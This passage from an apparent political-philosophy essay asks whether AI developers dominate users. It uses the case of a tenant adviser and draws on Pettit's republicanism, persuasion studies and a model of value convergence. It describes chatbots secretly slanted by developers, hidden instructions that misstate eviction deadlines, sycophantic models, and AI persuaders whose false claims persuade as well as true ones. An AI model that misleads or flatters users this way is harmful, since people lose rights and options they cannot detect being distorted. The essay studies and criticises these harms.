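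In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act of 1900 and gave their opinions before and after. On subjects that liberals tend to support, the conservative version moved members of both parties to the right. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of a larger rightward shift were about four times as high as with the neutral version. In the other task, each person played a mayor dividing a budget between four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't, although those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

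On the liberal topics, the neutral version also moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position, even though it was the researchers' own standard of balance. A developer faces the same difficulty when deciding what counts as a fair summary of housing law.

Maria also writes with her assistant, and the evidence about writing is less settled. *Reactive Writers* cites earlier work in which biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed in their writing and the attitudes they held afterwards. But Fisher and colleagues report that some studies of autocomplete suggestions found an influence and others found none.

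People can also resist a chatbot's influence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for higher or lower defence spending. The chatbot arguing for more spending won some people over when it talked about economic stability and national strength. People with strong views, especially at the political extremes, were more likely to hold firm or become more convinced of their existing views. Conservatives whose chatbot argued for cuts often changed the subject to immigration or distrust of government. Fisher's team had chosen obscure subjects to avoid such strong prior views. A tenant asking about an unfamiliar deadline is more like someone reading about the Lacey Act than someone arguing about defence spending, so she may be easier to mislead than the defence study suggests.

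### Persuasion, and how long it lasts

The largest of these studies tested open advocacy instead of a hidden slant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to research them, but the AI still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

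This isn't yet evidence of interference, because someone who changes her mind after hearing good arguments has had her options described to her without misrepresentation. The results bear on Maria because of how the AI persuaded people. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

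Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. They also point out that AI companies could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the best models, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, a landlord and a tenant who use the same assistant aren't evenly matched if it argues the landlord's side better.

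The effects faded a good deal. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

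So one slanted conversation would probably have only a small effect on what Maria believes by next year. Salvi's and Fisher's teams measured people's choices in the same session as the chat, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts. No one in these experiments used the same slanted assistant every working day for two years, so we can't tell from them whether daily use would renew the effect before it faded or teach people to notice the slant.

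For some interference, though, it hardly matters whether the belief lasts. If Maria's client gives up her flat in March because she wrongly thinks the deadline has passed, she will still have lost it in December, even if she has learned the truth by then.

### A model of many users pulled towards one point

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, use mathematics to explore how constant use of AI might affect a whole population. They mainly worry that personal assistants could hold people to their own past values. An appendix adds that values set by the developer could instead make everyone's values converge.

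Their model represents a person's values as a position on a set of scales. One scale is enough for an example, running from −1, for someone wholly on the side of landlords, to +1, for someone wholly on the side of tenants. The symbols are:

- *V*, the user's values.
- *M*, the assistant's working picture of the user's values, which shapes how it talks to them.
- *E*, the values that best suit the user's circumstances.
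- *C*, the developer's values.
- α (alpha), how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards *M*.
- λ (lambda), how quickly the assistant adjusts *M* to match the user.
- w_learn, how strongly experience pulls the user towards *E*.
- w_const, how strongly the developer pulls the assistant towards *C*.

Leaving out random variation and the influence people have on each other, two equations describe what happens at each moment:

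change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*) + w_const(*C* − *M*)

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + w_learn(*E* − *V*)

The assistant moves partly towards its user and partly towards its developer. The user moves partly towards the assistant and partly towards whatever experience teaches. Everything settles when both changes reach zero. Solving the equations for that point gives

*V* = (w_learn × *E* + *p* × *C*) ÷ (w_learn + *p*)

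where *p*, the developer's effective pull on the user, is α × w_const ÷ (λ + w_const).

The paper's default values are 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w_learn. It gives no default for w_const, but if that is also 0.1, then *p* is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.05. This is the same as w_learn, so every user settles halfway between *E* and *C*. For example, a group of tenants might have *E* at +1, a group of landlords *E* at −1, and a neutral developer *C* at 0. The groups would settle at +1 and −1 without the developer's pull, but at +0.5 and −0.5 with it, which halves the distance between them.

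The paper treats *C* as fixed, but the same formula applies if the developer changes *C*. Suppose the developer sides with the landlords and moves *C* to −1. The tenants now settle at 0 and the landlords at −1. Both groups have moved half a unit towards the landlords' end, although their circumstances haven't changed.

Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people use an assistant less as the gap between *V* and *M* grows. In the example with a neutral developer, the tenants are at 0.5 and their assistants are at 0.25. For that gap, the paper's formula with its default settings gives a 73 per cent chance that a tenant uses the assistant on a given occasion. The paper also includes a measure of sycophancy, from 0 up to 1, which represents how much flattery hides the gap. With sycophancy at 0.8, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

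None of the numbers in this model comes from observing people, and nobody has measured α for Maria's assistant or any other. If α is zero, *p* is zero too, and the developer's values have no effect on anyone. The model also assumes that users move towards their assistants, so it can't be evidence that they do, and it leaves out people who respond by holding firmly to their own views, as some did in the defence-spending study. It is most useful for showing how a small but constant pull, the same for everyone, could matter more than one persuasive conversation.

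Even a real pull on people's values wouldn't automatically be interference. Friends and neighbours pull on each other's values all the time, and Tomašev and colleagues find that strong enough social influence also draws everyone to the middle. But no single person decides where that middle is, whereas the developer chooses *C*. That difference would worry a republican, most of all if the developer moved *C* secretly and the assistant then misdescribed people's options to match.

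### Which of these choices are basic liberties?

Misleading Maria about an eviction deadline passes step 3 fairly easily, because Pettit's basic liberties include moving house and making contracts, and a tenant fighting an eviction is trying to keep both her home and her contract. But these liberties belong to Maria's client, who may never have used the assistant and could still lose her home because of its answer. Maria's own basic liberties are involved more directly when she asks about her own lease, health or job, or when the assistant shapes what she says to landlords on other people's behalf.

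Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, gives a more general reason to think that basic liberties depend on AI. People exercise many of these liberties through a few central institutions, namely health care, finance, the courts and public administration. Someone who can't get medical treatment, for example, may be unable to work. These institutions increasingly use AI to decide who gets what, so people now depend on the systems and on those who develop and run them. Maas argues that if citizens can't control or challenge the power this dependence creates, it is an arbitrary power over their basic liberties. Explaining the decisions wouldn't be enough to stop it being arbitrary, just as a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them is still a dictator.

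Maas's argument is about systems that make decisions about people, such as the software a hospital uses to allocate treatment, which a patient can't opt out of. Maria's assistant only advises, and a court decides whether her client has to leave. The argument applies to chat assistants to the extent that people use them to deal with institutions that make such decisions, for instance to appeal against a refused benefit or make sense of a diagnosis. Someone who relies on an assistant to understand her rights may lose them in practice if it describes them wrongly, even though it has no authority over her case.

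Hamilton argues that social media algorithms can shape what people think, as well as how they behave, without their noticing. He cites research that Facebook helped carry out, in which changing the mix of positive and negative posts in people's News Feeds changed the emotional tone of what they posted. He accepts that later studies have eased some fears that algorithms radicalise people. But in his view, the companies' unaccountable power to influence users in this way is enough to dominate them.

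Hamilton is right that unnoticed influence is especially hard to resist, and the readers in Salvi's study are a good example. But he treats almost any power to shape thought or behaviour as a power to interfere. He answers the objection that television and newspapers have the same power by saying that they may threaten republican liberty too. He also compares academics who tailor their research to journal rankings with a slave flattering his master. On Pettit's definition, a newspaper that argues honestly doesn't interfere with its readers, however persuasive it is. Hamilton's argument therefore needs Pettit's narrower definition of interference. An unnoticed slant matters when it misrepresents someone's options, and how much it matters depends on which options they are.

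A trivial case shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose Maria asks her assistant what to cook, and a secret instruction makes it praise one brand of tinned tomatoes. This is interference, because the developer has misrepresented an option, much as the chatbot did with the sponsored books. But the result is only a slightly worse dinner, which is too trivial to matter under Pettit's eyeball test because it gives Maria no reason to fear the developer or defer to it. Maas's argument also correctly implies that she isn't dominated, since nobody's access to health care or the courts depends on the tomatoes. Hamilton concedes that the stakes are low for the man in his example who secretly shops for an engagement ring, but still calls him dominated, and the same reasoning would make Maria dominated too.

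Step 3 therefore holds only for some users, depending on what they use the assistant for. The same developer controls the recipes and the tenancy advice, but someone who only asks for recipes and has no nut allergy has much less to complain of than Maria.

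## Does power that will probably never be used make anyone unfree?

Suppose the company behind Maria's assistant has nothing against tenants. It could make the model misstate eviction deadlines this afternoon, but it almost certainly never will. Suppose also, for now, that step 4 is true, so Maria has nowhere else to go and nothing restrains the company. Pettit would conclude that the company already dominates her and that this makes her less free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would reply that interference that probably won't happen takes away very little freedom, however much power the company has.

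### The probability view

Carter and Kramer hold a strict version of negative liberty. On this view, as the philosopher Moen describes it, someone else's power to interfere isn't enough by itself to make a person unfree. The view therefore seems to wrongly count the slave who wins his master over by flattery as free, but Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain how it can handle this case.

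They argue that a person's freedom depends on which actions she could perform in combination. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared liberties to railway lines, on which an early choice can lead to a main line with many branches or into a siding. The slave can speak his mind today, and he can go to market next week, but if he does the first, his master will stop him from doing the second. He therefore has fewer combinations open to him than a free man, even if he never tries one that his master would block.

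Carter and Kramer also weigh each possible interference by how likely it would be *if the person tried to act*. Suppose the developer ignores quiet users but retaliates against critics. Maria keeps quiet, so the chance that the developer will sabotage her work is 0.1 per cent. If she campaigned against the company, it would be 20 per cent. On the probability view, she is already less free than she looks, because she can't both campaign and count on her assistant. So a clean record and a low risk don't by themselves show that someone is free.

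Carter and Shnayderman accept that the slave of a master who would tolerate anything could be virtually as free as anyone else, but only on three conditions. The master must be extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave does. He must also be extremely unlikely to sell the slave or give him away, or to die without having arranged his release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". An AI company could come closer than a slaveholder to meeting the first condition, since it may have no motive to mislead tenants, whatever Maria does. The other conditions would be harder for it to meet, because companies often change hands or go bankrupt.

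Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that when liberals and republicans agree about a case, they might be describing the same thing in different words or two things that usually go together. Slavery is a poor test of which explanation is right, because masters have so often used their powers. AI developers may be a better test, since they have a great deal of power but seem to have little wish to misuse it against most users.

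Goldwater says that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether anyone interferes with a slave is a matter of likelihood. Pettit doesn't think this likelihood explains why the slave is unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated."

### When the risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent

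Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer will secretly turn the model against tenants next year, because its chief executive owns a lot of flats and resents housing law. If that happens, Maria will give the wrong deadline to all 100 clients who ask her for one, so the expected number of misled clients is 0.2 × 100, or 20. Then the chief executive retires, a former tenants' lawyer takes over, and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, which reduces the expected number to 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. If the yearly chance stayed the same for ten years, the chance that the developer would turn the model against tenants in at least one of them would be about 1 per cent under the new chief executive, compared with 89 per cent under the old one.

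For Carter and Kramer, almost everything that was wrong has gone, leaving only a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that Maria's clients will lose options the law gives them. Carter and Kramer needn't treat this chance as negligible. If a million tenants rely on the same model, the expected number of misled tenants is still 1,000 a year, because the developer would mislead all million at once in one year out of 1,000.

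Pettit would agree that Maria has much less to worry about. In his 2026 paper, he treats the probability of interference and the power to interfere as separate grounds for concern. The probability has fallen two-hundredfold, but the power hasn't changed, because the new chief executive can do everything the old one could. Maria's clients are safer only because of who got the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the aim should be to make a master less of a master, either by curbing his power or by making others less dependent on him, rather than to make him a better person.

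The disagreement becomes clearer if the risk instead falls by the same amount because an inspector can now catch and punish the company. Pettit would say this makes Maria freer in a way that the change of chief executive didn't. Carter and Kramer would say the two changes leave her equally free, provided the risk really is the same after each.

The republican answer is attractive because nobody wants their legal rights to depend on an appointment in which they had no part. But a critic can ask whether this is just another worry about risk, and what else there is to complain about if the figure of 0.1 per cent already allows for the chance that the new chief executive will leave or change her mind. Pettit has to say that Maria would still be acting by the company's permission, even if she could be almost sure of getting it. Whether that counts as a loss of *freedom* is partly a question of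 emphasis. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notices that "She will not interfere, but she could" makes people sympathise with republicans, while "She could interfere, but she will not" has the opposite effect, even though the facts are the same in both cases.

Carter and Shnayderman also object that theories that look only at what is possible cannot explain why the same power matters more to some people than to others. The Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, gave the government new powers over everyone in the country, but it plainly mattered more to Musa, their imaginary Pakistani student of nuclear physics, than to Joe, a Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota. Their target is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which, unlike Pettit's, drops the requirement that a power be arbitrary. Pettit can explain why Musa has more to fear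 than Joe from the same power, because he also counts probability.

In practice, the two sides may not be far apart. Nobody has a figure like 0.1 per cent for any real developer, and the people best placed to estimate one work for the developer. Kramer himself thinks that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely should usually try to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. That advice is harder to apply to AI, because OpenAI used the same power to release the flattering version of GPT-4o and to withdraw it. Preventing a developer from changing its model would protect Maria from a misleading update, but it would also stop the developer from correcting a mistake about housing law.

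### If everyone could gang up on you

Critics also object that if unused power is enough to dominate someone, as the republican view holds, almost everyone seems to be under somebody's power. The main difficulty for Pettit is large groups rather than individual strangers. The law punishes a stranger who attacks a passer-by, but a large enough group might overpower the law.

Simpson imagines a slave so strong that it takes two of his three masters to interfere with him. If one master is ready to attack and the others refuse to help, the slave clearly depends on those two, since either could decide to help. Simpson argues that even if all three masters are kind, they still dominate the slave, because he would be wise to keep their favor and only their good will restrains them. Pettit says that good will can't make a slave free.

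Simpson's real-life example is a young Dalit man, from the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker. Over time, the other villagers come to reject the caste system, and he stops thinking about the danger. But they could still attack him together, since only their convictions have changed. Because everyone lives among people who could do this, Simpson concludes that nobody can have republican freedom. Kolodny (2023) reaches the same conclusion because he thinks you would plainly suffer interference if every other person and organisation willed it.

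Simpson adds a dilemma about government. Pettit relies on the people to restrain the state, if necessary by revolution, which is a power they have only as a group. But if they can combine against a government, they can also combine against one citizen, and if they can't, nothing stops the state from dominating them all.

Lovett and Pettit replied in 2019, and Pettit's 2026 paper restates and adjusts their answer. The main distinction is between what an existing agent can do and the possibility that such an agent might arise. A master who could whip his slave already has that power. Strangers who might form a gang don't yet have a gang's power, and people should worry about them only in proportion to the risk. Pettit therefore agrees with Carter and Kramer only about powers that don't exist yet.

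The requirement that a dominator know of its power also matters here. Pettit imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in a confrontation he started. If each wrongly thinks he is the only racist there, they are strong enough to throw the newcomer out but, on Pettit's account, do not yet have the power to do so. Kolodny answers that ignorance is hardly an external restraint, and that people will probably discover what they can do. Pettit grants this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to begin.

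To answer the point about government, Pettit distinguishes *plan-making* groups from *plan-taking* ones. A plan-making group, such as a local council, assesses new situations and decides what to do about them. A plan-taking group, such as the council's lifeguards, has ready plans for a limited set of situations, such as a swimmer with cramp. Citizens who restrain their government are like the lifeguards. They have plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but no joint plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road don't thereby have a way of attacking cyclists together. Kolodny objects that the people could stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit replies that a shared plan for doing something doesn't include a shared plan for stopping.

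Pettit used to deny that a plan-taking team had a will. He now accepts that such a team can dominate people within the limits of its plans. Lifeguards, for example, would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who could swim.

This works better for citizens and governments than for the village well. Once the villagers have rejected caste, none of them expects support for an attack, so no group has the power to make one. But then the Dalit is free because of his neighbours' convictions, even though the same convictions in a single master wouldn't make his slave free. Pettit can reply that the master could act alone, whereas the villagers would first have to come together, but it isn't obvious why that difference should matter so much to the person they might attack. Simpson thinks it doesn't, and that any workable idea of freedom has to let people rely partly on each other's virtue.

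### One developer, several developers and a future owner

This objection does little to help the developer of Maria's assistant, because the developer is already a single organised agent. It doesn't have to find allies before it can edit a system prompt. It can also make new plans whenever it likes, so if tenants' claims became inconvenient to it, its managers could meet and decide what to do about them.

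The awareness condition doesn't excuse the developer either. It has never heard of Maria, but it knows that it can change what the model tells anyone who asks about evictions. There may also be ways to change the model that it doesn't know about, such as an innocent-looking edit to the system prompt that would make the model favour landlords. On Pettit's account, the developer doesn't have *that* power until someone there finds out. Companies still gain little by not investigating their own models, because a developer that knows it can instruct the model to mislead tenants already has the power that matters.

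Suppose three companies supply nearly all AI assistants and might one day agree to slant them towards landlords. If they have never discussed it and don't know what the others would do, they are only a possible dominating group, and Maria should worry about that possibility in proportion to its likelihood. They could become such a group without a written agreement. As in the café, it could be enough for each to know that the others would follow its lead. An industry body with authority to decide what every model says would already be a dominating agent. If it could only apply a fixed list of banned subjects, it would have a team's limited power, but if it could add whatever it liked to the list, it would be more like the council.

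A landlords' association that might buy the company someday doesn't dominate Maria today, because domination requires a capacity that is ready for use. An association that had signed the contract and only had to take possession would be a closer case. Carter and Kramer would calculate the risk: if there is a 5 per cent chance of a sale next year and a 10 per cent chance that the buyer would turn the model against tenants, the sale adds a risk of 0.5 per cent, five times the risk from the new chief executive. Pettit would also be concerned about that risk, but he would add that the present owner already has the power the buyer would acquire, along with the power to choose who gets it next.

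Gerald Gaus has a well-known example of a power that is very unlikely to be used: a former Soviet general in 1990s Ukraine who keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus, on the other side of the world, finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave them up. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* defends the republican view by accepting that the general did make people less free, even at that distance, and argues that his case reveals a gap in the institutions that ought to have controlled such weapons. Lovett and Christopher McCammon instead say that domination requires a social relationship in which people have to take account of each other. On either view, Maria's case is easier for republicans than Gaus's, because she uses the developer's product every working day and has to decide whether to trust each deadline it gives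 her.

### Newspapers, search engines and Maria herself

A newspaper could also print the wrong deadline, and some tenants would believe it. But every reader gets the same page, so lawyers and housing charities would see the error too, and the editor would be disgraced. Pettit might consider the fear of that disgrace enough protection. Simpson is more doubtful, saying that disapproval stops some theft but hardly all of it. The only newspaper in a remote town may therefore have some dominating power over its readers, if nobody else there can correct it.

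A search engine is more like an AI assistant. Its owner could push a tenants' charity down the results for people in a single town, and few of them would miss a page they had never seen. But searchers get several sources to compare, while Maria's assistant gives her one confidently worded answer. The e-book experiment by Salvi's team also suggests that a search engine's owner might find it harder to steer people than an assistant's developer would.

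So the argument does apply to search engines to some extent, but this isn't the problem that Simpson and Kolodny raise. If they were right, everyone would lack republican freedom and no law could supply it, so it would be useless as a political aim. A theory that identifies a few companies with unusual control over what people learn about their rights can still help governments decide where to look.

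Maria herself is a more awkward case, because her clients trust her at least as much as she trusts her assistant, and she could lie to them about a deadline. The natural reply is that she couldn't do so with impunity, since a client might show her letter to a solicitor and she might lose her job, but the developer might conceivably end up in court too. Carter and Shnayderman trace the difficulty to Pettit's use of "impunity", which they take to mean that punishment is impossible. On that reading, even a very small chance that a court would punish the developer would stop it from dominating anyone. If impunity instead meant escaping punishment in fact, nobody could ever be free, because any crime might go unpunished.

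Republicans need something in between, and it is hard to see how they could find it without asking how *likely* punishment is. Pettit can refuse to count the probability that a powerful person will be kind, but he can't so easily do the same with the probability that a check will work. A check is much more likely to work against Maria than against the developer. If she lies in a letter, her client has the letter as evidence, but a tenant whose adviser relies on a secretly altered model may never find out about the change.

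### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used Pettit's theory to argue against building a *superintelligence*, an AI far more intelligent than any human being. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if we're lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that this would be a disaster for human freedom, because even a kind superintelligence could interfere with people whenever it chose, so they would be free only as long as it let them be. Luck (2024) sets out the argument in detail and answers it in *Freedom, AI and God*.

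A superintelligence that acted only in people's interests would still be like a benevolent dictator. Sparrow thinks that consulting people before acting wouldn't be enough either, because citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that won't listen, and they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. He also doubts that its designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm anyone, and he isn't sure that a machine with such limits on its desires would still be an agent.

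Luck answers that the same is true of God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these traits that God is also perfectly good. Such a being could interfere with us at will, and we couldn't remove it. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist, and people who want God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

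Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He asks the reader to imagine that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests wouldn't stop the attack, but one that could act against them for good reasons would. Luck prefers the second, even though it dominates humanity. He thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while still leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right. He compares this to the power of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus thinks that removing that power entirely would deprive children of good care.

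Luck's reply does not challenge step 5, because he accepts that the superintelligence would dominate people and reduce their freedom. He denies only that this must be bad. If he is right, a defender of AI companies could admit that the companies dominate their users but say that the users are better off for it.

That defence is much weaker for a company than for God, because Swinburne's God can't turn bad and a company could, for instance under a new chief executive. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. The comparison with parents doesn't fit Maria either, since she is an adult who may well know more about housing law than anyone at the company. Luck's example of the alien civilisations shows that someone should sometimes be able to act against people's wishes. A developer may be right to make its model refuse to help with a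 poison, but that doesn't mean the developer should answer to nobody when it does so.

Sparrow's central point applies more easily to Maria's case, because it doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. The company's kindness doesn't count as a limit on what it can do to her. His pessimism applies less well, because he thinks people could never restrain a superintelligence, whereas governments can fine companies, break them up or shut them down. If the developer dominates Maria, that is partly because nobody has yet stopped it from doing so.

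### Promises that their author can rewrite

A developer might publish a promise never to slant its model secretly against any group of users. On the probability view, this could make Maria freer, because some staff would take the promise seriously and the company would be more embarrassed if caught breaking it. If the promise cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, Carter and Kramer would count that as a real gain, whatever the company's motives.

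Pettit, who insists on external checks, rejects this kind of protection. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit says that a person who comes to believe that interference is wrong may still prefer to interfere, out of weakness or malice. He makes an exception for an internal obstacle that leaves someone unable to interfere, as a phobia does. A company's written policy isn't much like a phobia, because the company can decide to change it.

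If Bob promises to keep the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard, only Andrea can release him from his promise. A developer that publishes a policy and reserves the right to revise it can release itself, so in this respect the policy is weaker than an ordinary promise. The developer can mislead Maria without breaking its word, as long as it changes the wording first. Calling the document a constitution makes no difference. Pettit distinguishes the limits that a constitution imposes on officials from the ideals that they are morally required to live up to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude may contain many good ideals, but as long as Anthropic can amend it alone, it does not limit Anthropic in the way that a constitution limits officials.

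Publishing the promise could still have some effect that a republican would recognise. Users and journalists can compare the company's conduct with its words, and if the company clearly fears what they would say, their reaction may become a check, because the promise gives them something to enforce. But they can enforce it only if they can see when the company breaks it. They would notice if it withdrew a popular model, but they might miss a hidden instruction about eviction deadlines, which is where Maria most needs protection.

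The wording of a promise matters too. OpenAI could say that its fifteen days' warning about GPT-4o was the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised, because nobody else had a say in what "plenty" meant. A promise to publish every change thirty days in advance would be more precise. If the company kept it, Maria would at least know what was coming and have a month to find another assistant, if there was one she could use.

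## Is a user who can switch to another model still dominated?

The argument about Maria assumes that she has no real way out, but at first sight she does. Several companies offer assistants that can draft a complaint to a landlord, and she could open an account with another of them this afternoon. A slave cannot switch masters this way, and someone who can leave another's power may not be subject to it.

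### The vegan supermarket

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what would be wrong with letting experts settle a model's values without consulting the people it affects. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling had warned that aligning AI with one moral outlook might lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". Steingrüber and Baum think this complaint could be about authority or coercion. Someone with authority can give commands that others have reason to obey, as a teacher can with pupils. Someone who coerces people restricts what they can do. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed restricts its passengers without ordering them to do anything, so the complaint must mainly be about coercion.

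If anyone is coercing the user, it is whoever sets the model's values. Acting through a machine is no excuse, since an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling what she does with her bank account. But whether they are coercing the user depends on what else she can do. Suppose an assistant refuses to order meat. If law or custom makes everyone shop through that assistant, its user can't get meat without great trouble. If she can use a different assistant or buy the meat herself, nobody has coerced her, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers while other shops are open.

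Anyone who argues that users should decide a model's values because this prevents coercion must show that a model's values can coerce people, that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that experts have no other way to avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims. For instance, the rules of a vote also rest on values that some people reject. The ability to switch models threatens the last claim most directly. If people can always choose among several assistants with different values, none of those assistants coerces them, even if experts chose the values of all of them. Steingrüber and Baum still see a place for public input in some settings, together with safeguards against monopoly and against assistants whose values are too alike.

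Pettit's idea of domination differs from authority and coercion because it includes power that nobody has used. The supermarket argument still partly applies. A supermarket that stops selling meat takes hardly anything away from its customers when there is a butcher next door, so its power to stop is hardly a power to interfere with them, whether or not it is used. Similarly, an assistant that openly refuses to draft complaints was already the weakest case of interference, and it interferes even less if a rival will draft them. Kolodny also thinks that power is less objectionable when people can escape it.

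But suppose the supermarket puts a vegan label on a beef pie. A vegan who buys it would have gone to another shop if she had known, but the label misled her, so she had no reason to. A false eviction deadline is similar, because Maria can't switch models to escape a change she can't detect. Steingrüber and Baum's examples are all of assistants and machines that visibly won't do something. Their argument is therefore strongest in the cases where Maria needs it least, since she can notice a refusal and switch.

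### Dependence and the cost of leaving

Lovett makes the ability to leave a relationship central to domination, though Pettit's 1997 definition doesn't mention it. On Lovett's account, one person dominates another more severely when the second depends more on their relationship, when the first has a greater advantage in power, and when that power is more arbitrary. In a passage that Taylor (2017) quotes in *Exit Left*, Lovett imagines a perfect market, in which everyone can enter and leave every relationship at no cost. Nobody would depend on anyone else, so nobody would dominate anyone.

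In practice, switching takes effort or involves some loss, and on this view people become more dependent as switching gets harder. If Maria could move to an equally good assistant in ten minutes, her developer would have very little power over her, even if it could still change the model whenever it liked. Someone who would lose her job by leaving would be in a much worse position.

Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, draws on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi to explain how this kind of dependence gives AI developers power over the people affected by their systems. One agent depends on another when she needs the other's action or resources to reach a goal. This gives the other agent power over her, because it can provide or withhold what she needs. Maas's example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. An applicant can't approve her own loan,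 so she depends on the bank and, through the algorithm, on the people who designed it.

Maas says this creates a *potential* for domination, which becomes more serious if nobody has to answer for the decisions. A loan applicant who can try several banks depends less on each one, and someone who wants spare cash has less at stake than someone buying a home.

Maria might want a correct letter by Friday. She knows how to write one, so she depends on the assistant mainly for speed. A tenant with no adviser who asks the same assistant whether she must move out on Monday depends on it for the answer itself. Maria's knowledge of the law is therefore a kind of exit, though she could gradually lose it if she stopped checking the assistant's answers.

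### Can competition do a regulator's work?

Most republicans want to restrain private power through law or by giving people a say. Taylor thinks they have neglected competition. He reworks Pettit's story about the alcohol cupboard so that Andrea, instead of relying on Bob, can choose from many key-keepers who offer different terms, and can drop any who prove unreliable. She would hardly need to give instructions, because key-keepers who ignored their customers' wishes would lose business. The ability to leave also makes complaints more effective. An employer is more likely to listen to a worker who has other job offers, so the worker may never have to take one.

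Taylor argues that in a perfectly competitive market nobody can interfere with other people's economic interests at will or with impunity, because a shop that charges too much loses its customers and a firm that pays too little loses its staff. He calls this a form of Pettit's "antipower". He also thinks competition is safer than most regulation, because officials need discretion to do their jobs and can abuse it. This makes his case more ambitious than Steingrüber and Baum's. He wants governments to make it easier to leave a relationship, through measures such as competition law and money for people who need to move, so that they seldom have to supervise it.

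Exit restrains the powerful only if it is legal, those who leave don't lose too much, and the powerful lose something. The two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o suggest how much the last condition matters. OpenAI gave way when subscribers cancelled in protest, but not six months later, when few people still chose the model. Other things had changed in those six months, so the cancellations may not explain the difference. But a company can more easily do without a small group of customers, even if they depend on its product the most.

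The economist Albert Hirschman, whose work Taylor builds on, noticed another problem. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to leave, even though they were the most likely to make it improve. Taylor concludes that making exit easier can at first harm the most vulnerable, because better-off people leave and stop complaining, but that it helps the vulnerable once they can leave too. With AI, the programmers and journalists who are best at spotting a model's slant may also find it easiest to switch. Taylor would make it easier for everyone else to follow, for instance by requiring developers to let users take their stored data with them.

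More basically, competition may not restrain a model's values as it restrains prices. Customers can see what a subscription costs but not whether the model has been instructed to play down tenants' remedies. Taylor's perfect market includes perfect information, which Maria lacks. Competition may even reward the wrong values. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative website design, reports that some scholars blame fierce competition for the manipulation, since a company that refuses to exploit its customers' weaknesses may lose them to one that will. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) describes an ambiguous relationship between competition and users' wellbeing on platforms that learn from users' data. The small group that tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release liked it, so competition could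 give developers good reason to make an assistant pleasant but little reason to make it candid.

Other republicans object to relying on exit even when people know what is wrong. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that workers need a way to object without leaving, because finding another job is expensive and they may end up with none. Taylor accepts that where governments can't create competition, they may have to give workers a direct say, but he wants this to be the exception. So whether users who can switch are still dominated depends a good deal on how hard it is to leave an AI assistant.

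### What it would cost Maria to switch

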